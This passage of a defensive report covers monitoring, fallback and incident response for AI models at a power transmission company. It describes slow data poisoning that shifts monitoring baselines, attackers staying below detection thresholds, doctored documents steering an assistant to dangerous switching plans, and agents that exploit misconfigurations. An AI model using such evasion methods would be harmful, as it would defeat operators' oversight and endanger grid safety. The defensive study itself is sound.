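| Answers reviewed per day | Engineers' time per day | Days until the alarm | Wrong answers given meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 minutes | 175 | 1,050 |
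| 5 | 50 minutes | 70 | 420 |
| 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18 | 105 |
| 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 4 | 21 |

The 350 reviews take 58 hours of work, however many are done each day. But the company doesn't know when the error rate will rise, so it has to pay for daily reviews even in months when nothing is wrong. Better software can't remove this cost, because the test needs correct answers (labels), which a person has to produce.

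Missed faults are harder still, because at two serious transformer faults a year the company would need 175 years to collect 350 real ones.

When true labels are scarce, grades from a second model can help detect rising error somewhat sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade many answers, estimates the grades' average error from a few true labels, and subtracts it. In the paper's question-answering test, each step had one true label and 15 machine-graded cases. The deployed model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. With GPT-4.1, the strongest of five graders, the alarm came at about step 450.

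This gain is useful but hardly removes the bottleneck, especially since the researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. In a separate image test, a method that used no true labels failed to raise the alarm during the experiment. The researchers' measure is also an average over the whole period since deployment began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline for some time.

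Cao uses the inputs to decide when to request labels. The company might normally review two answers a day, then review every answer once the drift test detects a shift. It could then collect 350 cases in under two days, if it could find 58 hours of engineers' time at short notice. Only reviewed answers can raise the alarm. In Cao's experiments, the detection delay grew as the label budget shrank when the monitor used labels alone, but stayed nearly flat when inputs could trigger more labelling. A second channel, which doesn't depend on the inputs, covers changes like the renumbered breakers. However, a harmless shift can make the monitor request almost every label, so a long heatwave could use up the year's reviewing budget.

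### When to return to the conventional system

In the joint guidance, CISA and its partners give an example of monitoring for a system that reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. Besides the outlier checks, logs and test attacks described earlier, the example includes dashboards that show the system's performance and network controls that limit where its data can go. The agencies also want vendors, managers and staff to review performance indicators together.

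Flagging unusual predictions would catch a model that suddenly recommends ten weeks of maintenance, but not one that has spent a year recommending slightly too little, because by then those predictions look normal. The company should add at least one check that compares predictions with what happened to the equipment.

The agencies leave operators to choose their own thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The company could use these:

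| Signal | Investigate | Revert |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from the scoring model | More than 20 a day for three days | More than 60 a day for three days |
| Faults that the fixed limit catches and the score misses | One | Two within 12 months |
| Switching plans blocked by the power-flow check | Twice the normal share | Five times the normal share |
| Evidence that the assistant's error rate has risen | 20 | 100 |
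| Model file with the wrong fingerprint | | Immediately |

For the time-series model, reverting means silencing its alarms and relying on the fixed temperature limits, which remain active throughout. For the assistant, the company can withdraw the switching suggestions first and leave the document search running. Whether staff can still do the work without help is a separate question. It is important to choose the values beforehand because a manager in the middle of a heatwave will have many reasons to delay reverting.

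If every brief dip below a threshold switched the model off, it would turn on and off repeatedly. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) suggest acting only when a drop lasts for a set period or number of observations. This delay suits a false-alarm count, but a wrong fingerprint needs no confirmation. Before the model is switched back on, the numbers should have returned to normal, and somebody should have found the cause and repeated the tests it affects.

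The agencies also expect operators to move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as their methods mature. The company would do better to keep fixed thresholds for deciding when to revert, because a learned detector can also drift, and the company would then need another threshold for deciding when to distrust it.

### Live indicators in the assurance case

In a dynamic assurance case, engineers attach measurements from operation to individual claims. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold puts the claim in doubt. The US standard UL 4600 for autonomous products requires such indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

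The company claims that the power-flow check blocks every plan that would break the grid's limits. A good indicator would compare the flow the check predicted with the flow staff measure after each switching operation. If the two differ by more than 5%, a line rating or another part of the grid model may be wrong, and an engineer can investigate before a dangerous plan gets through.

Herd and Heinemann turn such results into numbers. If *r* observations satisfy the indicator and *s* violate it, they calculate

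belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Nine good predictions and one bad one give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With 90 good and 10 bad predictions, the uncertainty falls to 0.02. The researchers then combine the recent results with the confidence from earlier tests. Because a few violations would hardly affect a simple total after thousands of successes, they apply an extra penalty that lowers the belief at once. The belief recovers slowly when the violations stop. The penalty makes the result deliberately cautious, so it is no longer an ordinary probability.

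Small compromises by staff can also undermine a case. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, study "practical drift", in which people relax one safeguard after another to get more work done and nothing bad happens. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. In tests, one safeguard worked 24 times out of 32, or 75%. After the airport relaxed it, it met the original requirement in six of ten uses, which lowered the combined estimate to 30 out of 42, or 71%. With an updated estimate of how often runway markings are obscured, the calculated risk of leaving the runway rose by 49% but stayed in the same category of the risk table. When the airport relaxed a second safeguard, the risk reached about 15 times its original value and exceeded the safety target, still without an accident.

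The same pattern could easily occur at the transmission company. In an invented example, staff raise the alarm limit from 4 to 4.5 to get rid of nuisance alarms, and six months later they lengthen the confirmation time from ten minutes to 30. Each change looks reasonable, and no transformer fails that year. Denney and Pai insist on measuring a relaxed safeguard against its original requirement. The company should likewise keep counting how many more replayed faults it would miss than with the original limit of 4.

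A monitor can detect that risk has crossed a threshold without identifying the data, hardware or model responsible, as *CENTRY* (2026) points out. Attaching separate indicators to separate claims narrows the search, but engineers still have to find the cause.

No one appears to have published a field trial of a dynamic assurance case in an infrastructure control room. Denney and Pai have a software prototype. Herd and Heinemann tested their method on traffic cone detection in a driving simulator that supplied every cone's true position, but a control room has no such record to check against. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes monitors for a nuclear inspection robot, but the work has so far covered only the design stage. The closest example of field use comes from medicine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*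 (2026) reports that ACR Assess-AI monitors image-reading AI at several healthcare facilities, and that experts review and follow up the results. This suggests that organisations can run such monitoring, though hospitals have radiologists who read many of the same images and can provide labels.

### What the monitors can miss

Monitoring compares current data with a baseline, so an attacker can try to move the baseline. Suppose the company recalibrates its temperature formula every month against the latest readings, and an intruder lowers one transformer's reported temperature by an extra 0.5°C each month. Every monthly comparison looks normal. After 18 months, the transformer is 9°C hotter than reported, and the formula has adapted to the false values. CISA and its partners say threat models should include data poisoning, but they give no method for detecting poisoning this slow.

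The company can keep a second, fixed baseline from the day it commissioned the equipment. The false readings would move further and further from that baseline, but so would accurate readings from an ageing transformer. An engineer should therefore check the equipment with a separate thermometer before accepting a new baseline.

An attacker can also stay below the thresholds. In the CUSUM chart, a lasting shift of less than half the normal spread doesn't build up, and an attacker who keeps the assistant's error rate below 1.8% would probably escape the sequential test. More worryingly, the attacker may need only one success, and a single dangerous switching plan among 5,000 correct answers barely changes the error rate or any other average. The power-flow check and the limited permissions therefore have to stop rare, well-chosen attacks. The company can also review every plan that staff intend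 to carry out, since there are few of them, and keep a separate random sample for the statistics.

More monitors also produce more alerts. If the company ran a separate sequential test for each of its 400 transformers, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it could expect up to four false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold from 100 to 40,000 would bring the chance of any false alarm across all 400 tests back to 1%. Each test would then need about 800 reviewed cases to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, which is more than any company will review for every transformer.

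Alerts protect people only if staff act on them. Srivastava treats an expired permission as no permission, and the company can extend that rule by automatically switching off a function if nobody responds to a serious alert about it within a day. The company should also test the monitors by planting a known failure, such as a deliberately wrong answer in the review queue, and measuring how long it takes for somebody to act.

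Retraining can leave the company with too little evidence about any single version. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep refining models with new plant data, which can reduce false alarms. But reviewed cases from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. With five reviews a day and a new version every month, the sequential test gets about 150 cases per version. It needs around 350 to detect a rise to 3%, so the next version would usually restart the count before the test detected the rise. A company that can do only five reviews a day should therefore wait at least three months between versions, except when an update fixes a security flaw.

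## Can staff override the model and run the plant without it?

The transmission company's thresholds for reverting to conventional systems work only if somebody overrules the model and then keeps the grid running without it. Most guidance depends on the same condition, usually under the name "human in the loop". Thapa and colleagues warn that nominal authority may not give staff effective control. An engineer with the authority to reject a switching plan may still approve a bad one because two other alarms are sounding.

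### How people treat advice that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the aid has reported nothing. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had an aid that announced most of the events they were looking for. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

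If control-room staff accepted bad switching plans that often, human approval would stop only about one in three. The students were novices with little to lose, so the company can hope its staff would do better. But experience isn't a complete defence. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a similar test with airline pilots, who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

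The time-series model can cause the other kind of error, in which staff stop looking because no alarm has sounded. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave 24 people several flight tasks while automation monitored the engines. People noticed about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the engines did well in both conditions.

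The company wants a reliable model, but reliability makes it harder to keep staff alert, especially as they always have other work. Making the model worse would not be sensible, but the company can plant occasional errors in staff training and have one person on each shift look at temperature trends without the model's scores.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 participants and answers from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

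Explanations can also help if they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When a maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot, people accepted fewer wrong routes. In a switching plan, a line such as "this loads line 7 to 780 of 800 amperes" is more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the transformer should come out of service, because an engineer can compare the figure with the meter.

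A stronger measure is to make people think before they see the model's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that do this on 199 people and found that the designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Control-room staff would probably find ways around a screen that delayed every answer, so the company could reserve the delay for plans that disconnect customers or affect a line where a crew is working.

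None of these participants ran a power grid, and most of the tasks were easier to learn than grid switching, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size. The company therefore has to test its own staff by inserting bad plans into simulator sessions and counting how many they reject. By the same arithmetic as for a model's failures, rejecting all of 29 independent bad plans would suggest that staff miss fewer than one in ten, at least in a simulator, where they partly expect bad plans.

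### Timing a bad switching suggestion

Even staff who recognise a bad plan may do so too late. Thapa and colleagues argue that plants should measure the time from the start of unsafe AI behaviour to effective containment, a safe fallback or a handover of authority. AI-security researchers mostly measure how accurately or quickly software detects a problem, but after detection people still have to validate and interpret the alert, get approval, act, and confirm that the danger is over.

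Suppose the assistant suggests opening a breaker, and the plan passes the power-flow check because nobody has recorded that a nearby line went out for maintenance that morning. Staff open the breaker, and another line then carries 900 amperes, above its limit of 800. It can carry this load for 20 minutes before a relay disconnects it. The times below are illustrative and measured from when the breaker opens.

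| Step | What happens | Minutes at first | Minutes after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | SCADA raises an overload alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Validation | Staff compare the meters at both ends of the line | 4 | 4 |
| Interpretation | Staff connect the overload with the switching plan | 12 | 3 |
| Approval | Staff find somebody who may reverse the plan | 15 | 1 |
| Action | Staff close the breaker and turn off switching suggestions | 3 | 3 |
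| Confirmation | Staff check the current and look for other plans with the same error | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 45 | 22 |

At first, staff relieve the line after 35 minutes, 15 minutes too late. Approval is the slowest step, and a better detector could save at most one minute. The easiest improvement is to decide beforehand who may reverse a switching operation. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) tells organisations to designate people who can carry out preapproved and tested containment actions. The alert concerns intruders who use AI agents to break into networks, but the advice applies equally well to a misleading assistant.

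Even with approval cut to one minute, staff would need 21 minutes to relieve the line, so they also have to interpret the alarm faster. The alarm screen could show the most recent switching operations beside every overload, and the procedure could include a step where staff consider reversing the last operation before they work out why it went wrong. Relieving the line would then take 12 minutes.

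Reversing isn't always safe, though. If the breaker had isolated a faulty transformer, closing it would reconnect the fault, and if a crew had started work, closing it could kill someone. So the preapproved action has to include the normal checks on permits and equipment, and staff need a second option, such as shifting power to another route.

The slowest step depends on the failure. With the false note about a sensor fault, staff accept the assistant's explanation and consider the matter closed. The next sign of trouble might be the fixed temperature alarm three hours later. Detection would then be the slowest step, and preapproval would not shorten it. The company should time both kinds of failure from the moment the assistant gives the wrong advice, because timing from the first useful alarm would leave out those three hours.

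The SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) found that industrial organisations detected nearly half of their cyber incidents within 24 hours and contained 60% within 48 hours. Nearly one in five took over a month to fix. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that detection slowed in the following year's survey. These surveys cover incidents of every kind, few of which probably involved a model, so they don't predict how long a bad switching plan would last. But they suggest that 22 minutes is an optimistic containment time for a poisoned manual that nobody suspects.

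### Working without the model and working by hand

Running a grid without the models is much easier than running it by hand. With both models off, staff still have SCADA and remote control of the breakers, and they can write switching plans themselves. In strictly manual operation, SCADA is also unavailable or untrustworthy, so staff have to go to the substations, read the gauges and operate the equipment there.

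On this harder task, The IT Nerd repeats an industry coalition's figure that only 15% could sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure comes from SANS Institute's 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey, published on 10 November. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that SANS surveyed 696 industrial security professionals. SANS sells security training, and seven vendors sponsored the survey.

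The coalition's version omits that another 40% of organisations didn't know whether they could run by hand for two days, so it doesn't show that 85% can't. About 45% gave some other answer, and the 40% had presumably never tried it or never heard the result. For assurance, the 40% may be the more worrying figure, because a single long drill would have given those organisations an answer.

People further from the plant seem more confident. In a separate survey that Hinton describes, every security executive who answered expected production to continue after an attack. The executives may know about arrangements that the security professionals don't, but they are at least as likely to have read the plan without ever seeing anyone carry it out.

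Having a plan is a less demanding standard, and 56% of organisations met it in the 2023 edition of the SANS Institute survey. They had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual way during a cyber incident. The two surveys asked different questions, so manual capability hasn't necessarily fallen sharply since then. A plan that works for an afternoon can also fail on the second night because the people who know the equipment need sleep.

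As a rough estimate, suppose the company's 400 transformers are in 80 substations, and safe manual work requires two people at each, in eight-hour shifts. The company would have to fill 80 × 2 × 3 = 480 shifts a day. Few transmission companies employ that many qualified people, because remote control made most of those jobs unnecessary decades ago. The company could staff only the 20 most important substations, which would take 120 shifts a day, and accept less precise control elsewhere.

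### Skills that fade and drills that reveal it

People can lose skills they no longer use, and cognitive skills seem to fade before manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact after years of automated flight. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The corresponding risk at the company is that engineers could still operate every breaker but no longer know offhand where the power will go.

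Newer evidence about AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the proportion where doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. Still, a drop of about a fifth within months is reason enough not to assume that control-room staff will keep their skills for years.

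In a drill for the company, a supervisor might turn off both models at an unannounced time while staff in a simulator deal with a recorded heatwave. Staff have to find the overheating transformer from temperature trends, look up its limits and write a switching plan. Observers record how long this takes, how many plans the power-flow check blocks, and whether staff need help from the one colleague who remembers how the work was done before the models. The same shift then handles a comparable case with the assistant. If writing a plan takes 40 minutes without the assistant and the equipment can wait only 20, the manual fallback is too slow to protect the equipment.

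One drill result isn't enough, because the best shift may have been on duty. Every shift should do the drill, and new employees are the most important to test, since they may never have written a switching plan without the assistant. The company can repeat the drill every few months and treat it as a warning if staff take longer than before. It can also have staff write some routine plans without the assistant each month, which takes little effort and keeps them in practice.

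Drills should include the spare instruments. Large transformers often have a dial thermometer on the tank, and crews can carry portable thermometers and gas analysers. During a drill, a crew should drive to the substation, take the reading and phone it in. This would expose a missing key, a gauge that nobody has calibrated since 2015 or a telephone system that depends on the network under attack. (It would also settle arguments about how long the drive takes.)

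Tabletop exercises cost much less. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that has gone wrong. Such an exercise can reveal that two managers each believe the other has the authority to switch off the assistant, but it doesn't test whether anyone can run the grid afterwards.

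### Cutting the plant off from everything else

The company might have to disconnect its plant from other networks even if both models are working. On 5 May 2026, CISA announced CI Fortify, a planning initiative for such emergencies. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) explains that operators are to assume that their telephone companies, internet connections and vendors are unreliable and that attackers may already be inside the plant network. The initiative isn't binding, but the law firm expects courts and insurers to refer to it after an incident.

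In July, CISA (2026) published a more detailed guide with Australian, other US and international partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's edition, *CI Fortify* (2026), tells operators to identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, and the customers who depend on it most, such as military sites and other essential services. The operator sets a delivery target for those customers, for instance in megawatts. It then groups its systems by importance and exposure, maps every connection to the vital systems, builds points where staff can physically disconnect them, and tests the plan.

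The agencies illustrate gradual isolation with a fictional electricity transmission company. If the company in this report followed the five steps, it would remove its AI one part at a time.

| Step in the guide | Likely effect on the company's models |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop remote workers reaching the plant network | The vendor can no longer repair the time-series model from outside |
| 2. Stop remote access from the company's own premises | The model engineer has to use a terminal inside the plant network |
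| 3. Cut all links between plant and other networks | The assistant receives no new alarms or readings |
| 4. Cut less important links to other plant networks | Power-flow calculations lose some of the neighbours' measurements |
| 5. Isolate the vital systems completely | The time-series model stops helping unless its server is among them |

The company could easily miss that the third step also cuts off live data to the power-flow check, which runs on the business network beside the assistant. Staff would then be writing their own switching plans in a crisis without the software that checks them. The company should keep a second copy of the check inside the plant network, which would be useful even if it never bought another AI product.

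The time-series model probably isn't vital by the guide's definition, because the fixed temperature limits can protect the transformers without it. Leaving it out of the isolated group also keeps another complicated server away from the vital systems. But staff then lose the earliest warnings when the grid may be under the most strain.

Isolation can fail if plant systems have hidden dependencies on the office network. The guide says plants often rely on office networks for login services, backup systems, virtual servers and time sources. If the historian takes its time from an office server, its clock will drift after staff cut the link, and readings from different substations will gradually stop lining up. The time-series model could then raise alarms about healthy transformers. The agencies therefore recommend periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing one may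 not reveal what the others need from it.

The guide also advises operators to keep a printed copy of the isolation plan, define the trigger for each step in advance, and keep checking that nobody has reconnected the networks by mistake. Outside help may be scarce because every operator in the region will be calling the same vendors. Complete physical isolation may not be feasible at scattered sites that depend on a telephone company's lines, so the guide recommends strong encryption on a separate device and a plan for losing the connection.

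### When the model is the suspect

After the assistant produces a dangerous switching plan, investigators need to know whether it made an ordinary mistake, followed a doctored document or had been tampered with. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that conventional incident response doesn't adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. Without good records, an organisation may be unable to tell how far a problem extends and may shut down far more than it needs to.

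| What to preserve | Why |
|---|---|
| Model version, file fingerprint and randomness setting | Investigators can repeat the run on the same model |
| Standing instructions and the staff member's question | The vendor may have changed the instructions since |
| The exact text of every retrieved document | An attacker may have restored the original ticket |
| Tool calls, their results and the account that made them | They show which ratings and readings the power-flow check used |
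| The screen that staff saw, and who approved the plan | They show what could have warned the person who decided |

The company has to store these records itself. OpenAI keeps the data customers send to its models for 30 days by default, and under some contracts doesn't keep it at all, according to *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Darinor. If an engineer discovers a false manual in April, the provider's record of a January plan based on it may be gone. Darinor suggests capturing the records in the software around the model, which handles every input before the model does, and keeping them where the agent can't rewrite them. The archive will contain network diagrams and outage schedules, so it needs as much protection as the originals.

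With the records, investigators can repeat the incident on an isolated copy of the system. Because a language model's answers vary, one run proves little. Suppose they run the original question 20 times with the suspect ticket and 20 times without it. If the dangerous plan appears 18 times with the ticket and never without it, the ticket is almost certainly the cause. If the plan appears just as often without the ticket, they should check the standing instructions, the other documents and the model version. If it appears only once in all 40 runs, it was probably a chance error, which is harder to fix. Investigators should do these runs promptly, because a hosted model may change.

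Quarantine should stop the damage without destroying evidence. Staff disable the assistant's account, withdraw every plan awaiting approval and freeze the document collection. If they suspect a document, they also turn off the document search, because an engineer could find the same false number there. They should not ask the suspect assistant to summarise its own logs. If investigators suspect the weights of the time-series model, they silence its alarms and copy the server's memory and disk before restarting anything. CISA recommends practising this kind of evidence collection in advance.

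Official advice on AI incidents is new and only partly addresses this question. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including preparation, monitoring, evidence, shutdown, recovery and reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. They recommend giving agents the least access they need, building a way to stop them quickly, defining severity levels, and running drills. They also advise designing security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

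The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. One example is manipulating physical equipment without authority. Under a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed by the attacker, so a doctored ticket that leads to a dangerous plan is an ordinary cyber incident. A hallucinated breaker number may be neither a control incident nor a cyber incident, since the assistant broke no rule when it drafted the plan.

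During an incident, the company won't know which of these it is facing, so it should respond to all of them in the same way and classify the incident afterward. It should also record near misses. If the power-flow check blocks a plan that would have cut off a hospital, the grid is unaffected, but the company has learned that something is wrong with the assistant or its sources.

The company has to tell the control room first, including the incoming shift, because staff may be about to carry out another plan from the same source. It then has to tell the vendor, which has to warn the model's developer if the model may be at fault. The company should directly tell neighbouring operators that use the same product, since the vendor may be slow to tell other customers that its product is under suspicion. Legal deadlines for reporting to the authorities start whether or not the investigation has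 reached a conclusion. The company also has to receive reports from outside, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise setting up a channel for affected third parties to send them. For example, a neighbour that finds a false limit in a shared manual needs a telephone number that somebody answers at night.

The agencies want organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. For the company, that means withdrawing the false document completely, then repeating the attack to see whether it still works. Staff should also see what went wrong, because people who have only been told that the assistant is "fixed" may trust it as much as before, or never use it again.
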